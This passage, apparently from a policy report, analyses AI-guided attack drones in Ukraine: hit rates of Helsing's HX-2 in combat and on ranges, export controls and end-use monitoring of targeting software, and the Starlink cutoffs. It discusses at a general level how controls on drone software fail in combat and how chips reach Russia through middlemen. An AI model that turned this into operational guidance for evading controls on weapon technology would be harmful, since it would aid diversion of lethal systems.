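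The source spoke of "our end-users", which suggests someone on the selling side, but 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* attributes the figure to the Ukrainian defence establishment. It also cites the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, which warned that the claims were hard to verify. Even if demand did rise, the reason may have been the loss of Starlink rather than the drone's reliability. The HX-2 has its own radio link, so a unit that has lost its satellite connection may choose it even if it is mediocre, because drones that depend on that connection can't fly.

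The HX-2 then passed the German army's live-fire trials at the Meppen test centre in the week of 9 November. The Virtus, a similar drone from the German firm Stark, had passed in late August, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). Testers looked at the last part of an attack, from the approach to the explosion. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) notes that the procurement office did not disclose how many drones it fired or how many hit.

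| HX-2 results | Hits | 95% interval | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munster, Germany, October 2025 | 17 of 17 | 82–100% | Leaked German trial results |
| Ukraine, 2025 | 5 of 14 | 16–61% | Ukrainian document |
| Altmark, Germany, December 2025 | Over 90% | No count given | General Carsten Breuer, Germany's top soldier |
| Pabradė, Lithuania, May 2026 | 15 of 17 | 66–97% | Axios, confirmed by Helsing |
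| Ukraine, 2026 | About 80% | No count given | Soldiers of the 59th Brigade |
| Portugal, autumn 2026 | 100% | No count given | Helsing |

The German results come from UNITED24 Media, and the Lithuanian result comes from *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania* (Litnarovych, 2026). The interval for the 2025 combat flights does not overlap with the interval for either trial with a published count.

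### Why drones do better on a range

Losses at each step from launch to aim compound, so a drone can miss most of its targets even when no single step looks disastrous. If launch, flight, link and aim each work 98 percent of the time on a test range, the drone hits 92 percent of its targets. If a combat crew gets 85 percent for launch, 80 for flight, 70 for the link and 80 for aim, it hits only 38 percent.

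Trials also tend to skip the early stages of an attack. The testers know where the target is and can wait for good weather, and the manufacturer's engineers are often nearby, as they were in Lithuania. In the Altmark trials, the target was the size of a truck. At Pokrovsk, the crew launched from a strip of woodland with a drone detector on a tree, and had to fly the drone several dozen kilometres into occupied territory before they could start looking for a target.

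Helsing's trial in Portugal was harder than most. The company told Rozouvan that the targets moved and that jamming blocked satellite navigation all the way to them. But Russian units study a drone and change how they jam it, which the people running jammers in an exercise don't do. A range also has few burnt-out trucks to confuse the software, and nobody there shoots at the drone.

Range trials are still useful. A drone that fails on a range will almost certainly fail in combat, and any test site could have exposed most of the HX-2's reported faults, such as a bad catapult, a camera without zoom or a missing program. Combat was necessary only to learn how the link and the software held up against current Russian jamming and camouflage.

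### Anduril, Quantum Systems and Stark

The US firm Anduril sent about 40 Ghosts, small reconnaissance helicopter drones, to Ukraine early in the war, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. They struggled against Russian jamming, and a person with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and the loss of satellite navigation would affect flight plans. Anduril redesigned the drone and delivered the new Ghost X to the front in December 2023. The company says the new model proved that it had fixed the earlier problems, but in early 2025 a Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers at a US Army exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor fault, which it says it has repaired.

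Anduril also sent Ukraine about 100 Altius drones in 2023. Two Altius drones crashed in US Air Force tests in November 2025, one after nosediving 8,000 feet. Anduril replied that its engineers run thousands of tests a year and that "we do fail … a lot", according to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company acknowledged that Altius and Ghost had struggled early in Ukraine, when jamming left many drones with hit rates of 10 to 15 percent.

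Most of the favorable reports on the Altius come from interested parties. Britain, which runs the fund that paid for a later batch, told Reuters that the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with the drones. Taiwan then reported a hit rate of 100 percent against targets at sea, according to *AI-Enabled Altius-600M Drones Demonstrate Precision in Taiwan Military Tests, Prompting Chinese Sanctions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. The Altius has probably improved, but the reports omit the total number of tests in which the two crashes occurred and the number of shots Taiwan took, so they cannot show by how much.

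The reconnaissance drone Vector, from the German firm Quantum Systems, is a clearer success. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* reports that Vector arrived in Ukraine with unreliable data links and little protection against jamming. Quantum Systems publicly admitted the problems and fixed them, and Vector became one of the best-regarded foreign drones there. American reconnaissance drones had early problems too. In April 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that several, including Skydio's, had glitches and were difficult to repair. Skydio says its drones can now navigate by camera at ten times the altitude they first could.

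Stark's Virtus drone improved without relying on combat use. In October 2025 it missed all four of its targets in British and German trials, two in Kenya and two in Germany. By December General Breuer was citing a hit probability above 90 percent, according to DroneXL (2026). The tests may have differed in difficulty, but a drone that hits 90 percent of the time has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing four in a row, so Stark very likely fixed something important. The successful tests took place on a German range. Resilience Media notes that European airspace is largely closed to such flights unless a defence ministry invites the firm, which is one reason companies go to Ukraine. Governments could remove that reason by opening more test ranges.

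### Merops and the interception rate

Advocates of learning in combat also point to the Merops interceptor drone. Ukraine's interception rate for Shaheds reportedly rose from 83 to 91 percent in six months, so the number getting through nearly halved, from 170 in every 1,000 to 90.

Merops may have caused much of the rise in the interception rate, but so may the rest of Ukraine's air defences, which the rate also covers. Crews gained experience, and Ukraine may have had more interceptors to launch. Russia can also change the rate by flying Shaheds at different heights, attacking better-defended cities or sending more decoys, which are cheap but may still count as interceptions when shot down. Merops would explain the whole rise only if, out of every 1,000 Shaheds, it brought down 80 that all the other defences would have missed.

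Comparing regions with and without Merops crews on the same nights would separate some of these causes. The speed limit of about 160 kilometres an hour that SpaceX put on Starlink terminals in October 2026 allows another comparison. Zelensky said the limit stopped Ukraine's fast interceptors from working, according to 24 Канал. If the interception rate fell in the regions that relied on those interceptors and not elsewhere, that would be good evidence that they had contributed to it.

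### How the learning loop works

When a drone fails, the crew tells the manufacturer what happened and, if possible, sends video and flight logs. An engineer works out the cause and changes the software or a part. The crew flies the new version and reports again. Anduril keeps engineers in Ukraine for this purpose. The crew near Pokrovsk had a support chat with Helsing and was expecting a visit from its staff. A senior sergeant there, Oleksandr Karpyuk, told DW that the HF-1 had also done badly at first. He said the drone hit more than half its targets in that sector after Helsing responded to feedback.

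The loop works best on obvious faults with a single cause, like a motor that will not start. It works much less well for small improvements, because a crew needs many flights to notice them. To tell reliably whether an update has raised the hit rate from 36 to 60 percent, a manufacturer needs results from about 70 flights with each version. The HX-2's few dozen flights in 2025 were not enough for that. Thousands of missions would be plenty if crews recorded which version they flew.

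Russian jamming also changes quickly. Ukrainian firms told CSIS that their opponents sometimes adapt within days, so a version of a drone may be outdated before engineers have measured its reliability. The next version may then perform no better, even though the engineers fixed a real fault. In that case, repeated fixes keep the drone usable but do not make it steadily more reliable.

The reports that reach the manufacturer are also a biased sample. A drone that loses its link far from the front may leave no video, and a crew that comes under fire may not write a report. Units that dislike a drone stop flying it. The German presentation said that about 40 percent of the HF-1s sent to Ukraine, some 800 drones, were still in storage. Karpyuk's praise is valuable, but he belongs to a unit that kept using Helsing's drones. There is a similar bias in which companies become well known. Quantum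 Systems is famous for learning from failure because it survived, while most firms whose drones never improved left Ukraine.

Secrecy makes this difficult to check. Helsing did not answer when DW asked for the HX-2's current hit rate, and the soldiers did not disclose some of its faults. Ukraine told Reuters that the performance of its weapons is restricted information. Both have a good reason to withhold this information, since Russia would like to know which drones it can jam. But secrecy also protects a company from embarrassment, and outsiders cannot tell which of these is the motive.

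The most serious gap is the lack of a public record of mistaken strikes. Crews tell the manufacturer when a drone misses because they want a better one. The manufacturer may never hear that a drone hit the wrong van, particularly if the crew lost the video or believed the van was military. The unit may even record the strike as a success. Engineers who work from these reports will make the drone better at hitting vehicles, but not necessarily better at telling a farmer's truck from an army one.

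### Who bears the cost of failure

When the motor failed near Pokrovsk, the electrician and the technician had to retry the launch in a place Russian drones were watching. A failed attack also leaves the target intact, and the ammunition in a truck that gets through can kill people in another unit. Ukrainian soldiers told Resilience Media that people can die if new technology works less well than what they already have.

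They also said that they might be giving up something that works 80 percent of the time. Suppose a crew flies ten drones a week. The familiar model gets eight hits and a new one, at 36 percent, gets 3.6, so after ten weeks with the new drone the crew is 44 hits behind. If fixes then raise the new drone to 90 percent, it gets one more hit a week than the old one, and the crew needs another 44 weeks to catch up, by which time the jamming will have changed again. The trade is much better if the new drone can reach targets that the old one cannot, as the industry source claims for the HX-2 around the city of Donetsk.

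Donors bear a cost too. Germany plans to pay €267.7 million for 4,350 HX-2s for its own army, or about €61,500 each, although the price includes warheads, software, ground equipment and simulators. A Hornet costs at most about $12,000. If Germany pays a similar price for Ukraine's HX-2s, the money for each one could buy Ukraine several Hornets instead.

The manufacturer's losses are smaller. Helsing received bad press in January 2026, but the German parliament approved its contract the next month. By June, a Helsing representative was calling the HX-2 "Ukraine-proven" in a comment to Litnarovych. Combat use is very valuable in marketing, but the label doesn't show how often the drone hit its target.

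Germany has been more careful with its own soldiers. Parliament allows the army to place series orders for drones only after they pass qualification, and firm orders so far cover only those needed for the tests, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), which carries the procurement office's text, says that development and testing partly overlap to save time, and that the contracts define when Germany can stop. Ukrainian crews were flying the HX-2 in combat about a year before it passed its live-fire trial in Germany, though perhaps in an earlier version. This difference can be defended because Germany is at peace and loses little by waiting, whereas Ukraine is losing people every day.

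### Whether Ukraine's consent is enough

Critics object that suppliers are using a partner's war as a test site, and the usual answer is that Ukraine agreed. Helsing says that Ukraine approved the HX-2 for frontline use after the tests and lists it in a central ordering system, and Karpyuk said he would keep working with it. A foreigner who withheld the drone to protect Ukraine would overrule people who understand the danger far better.

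A dying patient's consent to an experimental drug still counts, but the doctor must be honest about the odds and must not withhold a better treatment. By the same standard, Ukraine's consent is strong if it knew what it was getting. It is weaker if Ukraine expected three AI functions and received drones without them, or if Helsing promoted its near-perfect trial results without explaining that they are weak evidence of performance in combat. The leaked Ukrainian document suggests that Kyiv did at least find out and tell Berlin.

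Soldiers are in a harder position than their government because they follow orders and may not be able to refuse a drone they distrust. Units that can choose their own equipment have some protection, as the full stores of HF-1 drones show. Civilians near the target have no such protection, and those in occupied Ukraine have had no chance to consent. The usual defence in medicine, that the person at risk may also benefit, applies to them only loosely.

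Consent therefore answers most of the objection when the likely failure is a drone that crashes or misses in an empty field, but not when it is an attack on the wrong person. A supplier could reasonably let Ukrainian crews try a drone with an unreliable catapult, but should first test the drone's target recognition much more thoroughly.

### Trial data that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a record of every drone a crew unpacks, showing whether it launched, reached the area, found a target and hit it, along with the software version and the jamming conditions. A second drone would have to film the result, as one did when the crew near Pokrovsk hit its truck, and someone outside the unit and the company would have to judge whether the target was the right one. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of attacks hit the wrong target, reviewers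 would need to examine about 300 attacks and find no mistakes.

A hit rate alone would still not show whether the HX-2 was worth using. The same crews would have to fly it and an established drone in the same weeks, choosing between them by coin toss whenever either could do the job. Without the coin toss, crews would save each drone for the targets that suit it. Repeating the comparison after each major update, and flying the same version on a test range, would show how much of any improvement came from combat and how much could have come from range testing.

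Ukraine may already have some of this data in Delta. It could publish results for old software versions after about six months. If Russian jamming makes software obsolete within weeks, as the manufacturers say, figures that old should be of little use to Russia.

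## Do export controls and end-use assurances hold in wartime?

Ukraine makes several promises to the United States when it accepts American weapons. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *End Use Monitoring*, a chapter of the Pentagon's arms transfer manual, lists the standard ones. The recipient must use an item only for its intended purpose, give it to nobody outside its own government without written American consent, guard it about as well as the Americans would, and let American officials check that it is doing so. Ukraine seems to have kept these promises fairly well for missiles, but almost nobody outside the governments and firms involved can tell whether it has kept them for software.

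### How an American export gets permission

Suppose an American firm wants to sell Ukraine a guidance kit that locks on to a vehicle and steers a drone into it. The firm first has to work out which control list covers the kit. Because the kit is designed for a weapon, it probably falls under the State Department's Munitions List. A general-purpose camera module that can follow any moving object is more likely to be on the Commerce Department's dual-use list. The difference matters because many dual-use items can go to friendly countries without a licence.

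The firm then applies for a licence, naming the buyer, the product and its purpose. For more sensitive military items, the buyer and often its government also sign a certificate promising not to pass them on. If the firm's engineers will help Ukrainian units use or modify the equipment, that help also needs approval, because American law treats it as a "defence service". Congress receives advance notice of the largest sales, but when a firm sells directly to a foreign customer, the notice usually stays confidential to protect commercial information, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Outsiders therefore see little of the trade between AI firms and Ukraine.

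The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme monitors items supplied by the US government after they are delivered, and the State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks commercial exports. Golden Sentry officials look for misuse of ordinary items at least once a quarter and count the most sensitive items by serial number under a stricter regime called enhanced end-use monitoring. Blue Lantern officials investigate selected buyers before or after shipment. Fewer than a third of the cases they closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The figure is global and is a poor guide to typical exports, because officials choose cases that look risky.

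If Ukraine later wants to give the equipment to another country, the State Department must agree first. The department's questionnaire covers technical data as well as equipment. For electronic warfare systems, the department asks whether the owner will remove the contents of the database. It would be good to ask the same about a drone with a trained model on board. The rules on hardware can be very strict. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Demilitarization of Damaged and Destroyed Defense Articles* (2025) explains that Ukraine needs written permission to send a damaged Javelin launch unit to an American contractor for repair.

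The licensing system did not cover the coordinates that Task Force Dragon sent from Wiesbaden, because officers shared them under the rules for disclosing intelligence. Those coordinates were probably the most valuable AI-assisted help Ukraine received in 2022.

### Software, trained models and updates

The United States, the EU and Britain treat sending controlled software or technical data abroad electronically as an export. The German firm in the earlier example would therefore need German permission to send the update that allowed a drone to attack without confirmation, even though the Arms Trade Treaty probably does not require this.

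None of the three has a separate category for trained targeting models, so officials have to treat a model as software or technical data for some weapon on the list. This is fairly easy for a program that only steers attack drones and much harder for one that recognises trucks in any video. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a dual-use control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It covered only closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A vision model small enough for a drone uses a tiny fraction of that, so the rule would not have applied to it. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule.

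Khlaaf and colleagues describe a similar gap in American rules on personal data. A 2024 order restricts the sale of bulk sensitive data to hostile countries but not of models trained on it, even though an attacker can sometimes recover training data from a model. Ukraine's Avengers Labs has the same weakness in principle, because companies take away a model trained on its combat video.

Software updates are the hardest part to control. American dual-use rules let a firm send a bug fix to the same customer without a new licence, provided the fix adds no new functions. For military items, the State Department can approve a programme of support in advance. But an update that stops a tracker from losing trucks behind trees could count as either a bug fix or a new capability, and the firm is usually the first to decide which.

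The Commerce Department has generally held that a foreign customer who uses a program hosted on a remote server has not received an export of the program. The State Department may still regard access to a military targeting service as a defence service, and the supplier has to ask the department whether it does.

### European practice after delivery

EU governments issue their own arms export licences, but they must consider eight shared criteria, including whether the recipient respects humanitarian law and whether it might pass the weapons on. Germany normally makes the recipient promise to ask permission before re-exporting. An armed drone may also need approval under a separate German law on weapons of war. Since 2015, German officials have visited some recipients after delivery, mainly to check small arms.

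Britain puts most of its effort into assessing applications before it grants a licence. Its standard undertaking forbids some onward transfers, such as those for weapons of mass destruction, but does not generally require British consent for every re-export. Britain has no general programme of checks comparable to Golden Sentry.

Neither country publishes detailed audits of its weapons in Ukraine like those of the Pentagon's inspector general, so the American system can look worse than the European ones simply because its failures are public.

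### Faster sales in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has tried to speed up arms sales. In April 2025 it brought back the arms transfer policy from Trump's first term, according to the Congressional Research Service. An order in February 2026 gave the State Department 60 days to plan a smaller retransfer process and the Pentagon 90 days to set clear criteria for enhanced monitoring, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Seeks to Establish America First Arms Transfer Strategy*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026) presents these steps as a way to reduce delays. *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, interprets most of them as cuts to regulation.

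That February the Pentagon also finished moving the agency that runs Golden Sentry from its policy office to its acquisition office, according to Saliman's *DoW Finalizes Arms Transfer Realignment* (2026). The officials who count missiles in Ukraine now answer to an office whose main job is to get weapons built and delivered. The Pentagon no longer requires a special waiver to sell major equipment that has not finished operational testing, according to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Incorporation of Policy Changes for Foreign Military Sales Approval Requirements*.

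The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) set out new monitoring criteria in May 2026. They cover items that contain critical technical secrets or built-in encryption, or that are at high risk of diversion because they are easy to carry and hide. A targeting model could qualify as a critical secret. An audit printed the whole list of monitored items in January 2024, but the agency keeps the current list on a restricted website, so the public cannot see whether it includes any software.

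There is no sign yet that the list has become shorter. The 2024 version had 19 entries, and officials counted 21 types in June 2026, though they may have grouped the items differently.

### The audits of American weapons in Ukraine

The best-known audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024), found that as of 2 June 2023 inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in specially monitored equipment that Ukraine had received, or 59 percent by value. The equipment included Javelin and Stinger missiles, night vision devices and the Switchblade, a small one-way attack drone. Officials are supposed to count such items within 90 days of arrival and then every year.

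The American staff responsible for counting the supplied items left Kyiv just before the invasion. The Pentagon had no procedure for monitoring in a war zone until December 2022, and it had too few people to do the monitoring. Of 303 items that auditors sampled, Americans had counted 15 inside Ukraine and 47 at supply hubs in a neighbouring country, and Ukrainian forces had counted 73.

An overdue inventory does not prove that anyone stole or sold a weapon. A missile may be in a depot that nobody has visited, or a soldier may have fired it without reporting the serial number. The auditors said looking for diversion was beyond their remit, but warned that high overdue rates "may increase the risk of theft or diversion" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon's aid to Ukraine poorly tracked and monitored despite improvements*).

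J.D. Vance, then a senator and a critic of aid to Ukraine, drew a harsher conclusion in a January 2024 memo, which pointed out that Ukrainian forces had not inventoried any of 68 Stinger gripstocks (Office of Senator Vance, 2024). A gripstock is the reusable part of the weapon, so soldiers don't use it up when they fire a missile. This is a fair objection to the idea that combat use explains every gap, but soldiers also lose gripstocks in combat, and a missing count is not evidence that anyone sold them.

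The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that the overdue share had fallen from 60 to 12 percent of items by the end of May 2024. The overdue items were worth $200 million, about 8 percent of the $2.61 billion total. Ukrainian soldiers had started reporting every quarter, using barcode scanners, and listing the missiles they fired by serial number.

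The follow-up also makes the innocent explanation more convincing. Two-thirds of the items still overdue in April 2024 had entered Ukraine in 2022, and nobody had ever counted 91 percent of those. More than half of the uncounted items were missiles and other expendables, and the auditors thought Ukrainian forces had probably fired many of them. The records also contained the opposite error, as Ukrainian forces had listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or used up and later found them in stock.

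Records were weakest for weapons that third countries had transferred to Ukraine. The database had no inventory data for 30 percent of these, partly because the State Department could approve a transfer without telling the Pentagon staff who maintained the inventory. Since then, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Chapter 8 End Use Monitoring Administrative and Clarification Updates* has closed several audit recommendations by rewording the manual without changing policy. That may be enough where the wording was the problem, but it will not increase the number of inspectors in Ukraine.

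The Pentagon's tracking of similar equipment in Israel got worse during the war in Gaza, unlike its tracking in Ukraine. Its records covered 69 percent of items before the war and 44 percent in November 2024, according to Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025).

As of June 2026 the Pentagon had found no credible evidence that anyone had diverted or misused American weapons in Ukraine, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve's *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026). How reassuring this is depends on how thoroughly officials checked. If 1 percent of monitored items had gone missing, officials who checked 15 at random would find none missing 86 percent of the time (0.99 to the 15th power), but if they checked 303, that would happen only about 5 percent of the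 time. Most counts inside Ukraine now come from Ukrainian reports, which are much better than no reports but are not independent. Still, large-scale smuggling of Javelins would be hard to hide for four years, since some would probably have turned up in other wars.

### Which promises Ukraine kept

Ukraine seems to have kept its promise not to pass on the most sensitive American missiles. The clearest suspected breach involved ordinary weapons from several countries. In May 2023, anti-Putin Russian fighters based in Ukraine raided Russia's Belgorod region. Some apparently carried Belgian rifles and drove American armoured vehicles. Belgium had supplied its rifles for the Ukrainian army to use inside Ukraine, and it asked Kyiv to explain.

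Kyiv said the raiders were acting on their own. If so, someone had passed the rifles to a third party without Belgian consent. If the raiders were part of Ukraine's forces, there was no retransfer, but Ukraine had broken the limit on where it could use the rifles. The fighters might also have captured or bought the weapons. Someone on the Ukrainian side of the border made the decision, and Belgium learned of it from photographs rather than an inspection.

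The record on American rockets is different. Ukraine generally kept its 2022 promise not to fire them into Russia, and Biden relaxed that limit in May and November 2024 after Ukraine lobbied hard for both decisions. A supplier can also restore a condition, as the Pentagon reportedly did in 2025 when it began to review each proposed long-range strike.

When Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, it took American equipment across the border without asking, and the Pentagon then said the operation was consistent with its policy. A supplier that approves a use afterwards has no violation to report, so official statistics on broken assurances will miss cases like this.

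Promises about lawful use are the hardest to check. When Biden approved cluster munitions for Ukraine in July 2023, Ukraine promised not to fire them into Russia or at cities, to record where it used them and to clear the unexploded pieces after the war. The public has not seen those records. In June 2024 an American missile that Russia said had a cluster warhead broke up near a beach in occupied Sevastopol, killing at least four people. Russia's own defence ministry said its air defences had knocked the missile off course, so the deaths are weak evidence that Ukraine aimed at civilians.

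The United States also dropped a requirement that countries receiving American weapons give written assurances that they would follow the law of war. Biden introduced the requirement in February 2024, the State Department judged Ukraine's assurances credible that May, and Trump cancelled the requirement in February 2025. Ukraine no longer had to renew its assurances, though other American laws still forbid unlawful use of the weapons.

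None of the published promises covers how a drone's software chooses a target. The Pentagon manual provides for a letter of intent on the use of some donated drones. That letter would be a natural place to require that an operator confirm the target, but the promise would offer little assurance unless someone could examine the software.

### Why counting does not work for software

Inspectors can check a shipment of 1,000 missiles by serial number, since the total can only fall and each missing missile needs an explanation. But if 1,000 drones carry identical copies of a guidance program and someone puts another copy on a drone in a different country, an inspector who checks the original drones will still count 1,000 copies and find nothing wrong.

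An inspector could identify the file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so the inspector could confirm that a drone carries the approved version. But changing a single character produces a completely different hash. After a week of updates in the field, hardly any drone would match, and the hash would not show whether an engineer had fixed the camera settings or removed the requirement for the operator's confirmation.

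American officials track the Switchblade drone by a serial number assigned to its airframe. Scanning the number confirms that the drone is in the right depot but doesn't show what software it carries. This makes sense if the main worry is theft, but the number would stay the same if an update changed what the drone could attack.

The supplier can watermark a model by hiding in it a pattern of unusual responses that reveals who made it. The watermark could help prove that a rival had copied the model, but only after someone had obtained the copy. It would not help an inspector find the other copies.

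### Technical controls and how combat weakens them

Suppliers of software can build restrictions into the product so that they depend less on promises and inspections. Each has a weakness in combat.

| Control | What it does | Weakness in combat |
|---|---|---|
| User accounts | Limit a hosted service to approved people | Crews share logins, and a captured tablet may still be signed in |
| Logs | Record who used the service and when | A drone without a link sends no record, and its own log may not survive the explosion |
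| Geographic locks | Disable a program outside an approved area | False satellite signals can make a drone misjudge its position |
| Expiring keys | Stop a program unless the supplier renews permission | Units that cannot connect lose working drones |
| Encryption tied to one chip | Stops a copied file from running on other hardware | The drone has to carry the means to unlock the file, so skilled engineers may extract it |

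Starlink is the best evidence that such controls can work. Despite sanctions, Russian forces had obtained many terminals through middlemen and used them at the front for years. In February 2026, SpaceX and Ukraine began blocking terminals that were not on an approved list. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve reports that the loss of Starlink damaged Russian command and control, which helped Ukraine mount small counter-offensives. Russia had largely restored its command and control by the end of June.

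That success depended on a constant connection. SpaceX could shut out a Russian terminal because a terminal works only while it is in contact with the company's satellites. SpaceX can also change how Ukraine's own terminals work, and has capped how fast they can move and still function. A guidance program that works under jamming does not need a constant connection, which is why soldiers want it.

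Expiring keys limit how long a captured drone can be used, but they also disable a partner's own drones when those drones can't connect to renew. Suppose each drone needs permission every 30 days, and 5 percent of drones are out of contact when the renewal comes. A brigade with 1,000 drones would lose the use of 50 until it could connect them. If each key lasted 90 days and the drone tried to renew it every month, about one drone in 8,000 would miss three renewals in a row (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05), assuming each miss was independent. The real loss would be higher, because a unit that has no connection this month is likely to have none next month either. With the longer key, a captured drone might also work for up to three months.

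A geographic lock can block permitted strikes or allow prohibited ones. If a drone receives a false position, the lock may stop it from attacking a tank in Donetsk, or may let it cross the Russian border because its navigation system still places it in Ukraine. Matching camera images to the terrain would help, except where smoke or snow hides the ground. The lock also has to be updated when the supplier's policy changes. Biden's changes in 2024 would have required new maps on every drone, including those already in forward positions.

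Logs are most useful to a supplier that already has a reason to check them. Microsoft relied on its own business records when it restricted an Israeli military unit's use of its services in 2025. But such records cover only what passed through the service. If a Ukrainian analyst copies a target's location into another program, the supplier's log will record that someone viewed the map, but not how the location was used afterward.

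### Captured weapons and Western chips

American rules do not treat battlefield capture as diversion, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve. This is fair to Ukraine, which can promise not to sell weapons but cannot guarantee that Russia won't capture them. But the distinction hardly matters for controlling who ends up with the technology. Western officials said in March 2023 that Russia had sent Iran some captured Javelins and Stingers, which the American rules count as combat losses.

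An enemy may gain less from the software in a captured weapon than it first appears. Russian engineers took apart a Hornet without obtaining its program, and any program they did extract might already be out of date. But the program's ability to recognise a truck would stay current for longer than its method of resisting jamming. Russia could also test its camouflage against an extracted AI model, which it cannot do with a damaged circuit board.

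Western AI chips have reached Russian drones. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, said it had found a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American firm Nvidia for running AI models, in a Russian attack drone called the V2U. HUR said the drone could use AI to find targets by itself. The agency wants stricter sanctions, so it has a reason to publicise such finds, but it also published details of the components that specialists could check.

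This did not break any Ukrainian promise. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, and American rules forbid others to send such chips there. But engineers use Jetsons in robots, security cameras and student projects, so distributors sell them widely, and a buyer in a third country can resell them. Since March 2024 the EU has required its exporters to ban re-export to Russia in their contracts for certain sensitive goods. A real manufacturer will probably take that clause seriously, but a shell company that plans to close in six months has little reason to.

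Even when Russia can smuggle in AI hardware, it pays more for it. A basic kit for Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer that can run AI on a drone, has sold for about $250. If middlemen tripled that price, each drone would cost $500 more. That is trivial for a long-range drone that costs tens of thousands of dollars, but it could double the price of a cheap first-person-view drone. Export controls may therefore do more to keep AI off Russia's cheapest drones than off its most destructive ones.

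A Jetson is only a computer, so Russia had to write and train the V2U's targeting program itself or obtain it elsewhere. The V2U therefore shows that chips get past export controls, but not that Western targeting software has leaked.

### Who may export a jointly developed drone

Ukraine is becoming an arms exporter, which will test its retransfer promises in a new way. It has signed or discussed joint production agreements with 26 countries, according to American intelligence figures in the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve report. Since early April 2026, it has also signed ten-year defence agreements with Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that include Ukrainian weapon exports.

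Suppose a Ukrainian factory sells Qatar an interceptor drone for $2,000. If the drone contains $400 of controlled American dual-use parts (20 percent of its value), the factory will usually not need American permission. If it contains $600 (30 percent), the American rules may apply. The share does not matter for parts on the Munitions List, so a single $50 guidance module from that list would normally require the State Department's consent.

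These rules give Washington a good deal of influence over Ukrainian exports, but they also give Ukrainian firms a reason to replace American parts. If the firms did so, Washington would lose that influence and American suppliers would lose sales. France and Germany have tried to avoid this problem in their joint projects. Under a 2019 agreement, Germany will not normally block a French export if German parts make up less than 20 percent of its value.

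A trained model is harder to divide by country of origin. A German firm might write the program, train it on Ukrainian combat footage and run it on an American chip. German law would require a licence to export the trained model. Ukraine's say over exports would depend mostly on its contract with the firm, because export rules apply to the software and give no rights to the people who filmed the training data. Ukraine could demand the right to approve sales to other countries, as it already demands a copy of the model. It would then face the same difficulty as its own suppliers, because it would have to rely on the firm to report where the copies went.

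### Records that governments and firms could publish

The United States could disclose whether any software has ever been subject to enhanced monitoring, and how many potential violations in Ukraine the State Department has investigated. Neither disclosure would reveal where a weapon is. Once the operations concerned are over, it could also publish the assurances it has asked of Ukraine and each later exception, including when it was made and by whom. Readers could then tell whether Ukraine had broken a promise or Washington had dropped the condition.

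For hardware, inspectors could choose a random sample of items from the database and ask Ukraine to show each one or explain its loss. Units near the front could show theirs by video. For software, an independent auditor could compare the version that a government licensed with the versions on a sample of drones, and test whether any of them attack without confirmation. The auditor would need the supplier's help, and Ukraine's permission to publish even a summary.

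Firms that run hosted services could report how many accounts they closed for misuse and whether anyone logged in from Russian-held territory. Chipmakers could report on parts recovered from Russian drones. Many of these parts still carry serial or batch numbers, so Nvidia could identify the distributor that first bought a captured Jetson, though probably not the last seller.

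## What happens when a supplier cuts off or restricts a system

Ukraine has lost the use of an American system during fighting at least three times, in 2022, in March 2025 and in the autumn of 2026. A businessman ordered the first cutoff and a government ordered the second. Nobody has admitted to ordering the third, at least for the most important military satellite links.

### Starlink near Crimea in 2022

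In September 2022 Ukraine sent sea drones packed with explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Their operators steered them over SpaceX's Starlink network and lost the connection near the coast. According to Walter Isaacson, the biographer of SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, coverage near Crimea had never been on, and Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to enable it because he feared the attack would start a much larger war. Musk later said he would have agreed if President Biden had told him to. Isaacson's 2023 biography had originally said that Musk told engineers to switch off coverage there, but Isaacson soon corrected this.

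Musk also ordered a blackout in regions such as Kherson and Donetsk that year, again citing escalation, according to Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026). The word "blackout" implies that troops there were already using the service. If so, the order went further than the refusal over Crimea.

The refusal only delayed the attack on the fleet. Ukrainian sea drones reached Sevastopol on 29 October. In response, the Pentagon began paying for some of Ukraine's Starlink service in 2023, and a congressional aide told Associated Press that worries about Musk's control were part of the reason for creating Starshield, Starlink's military version.

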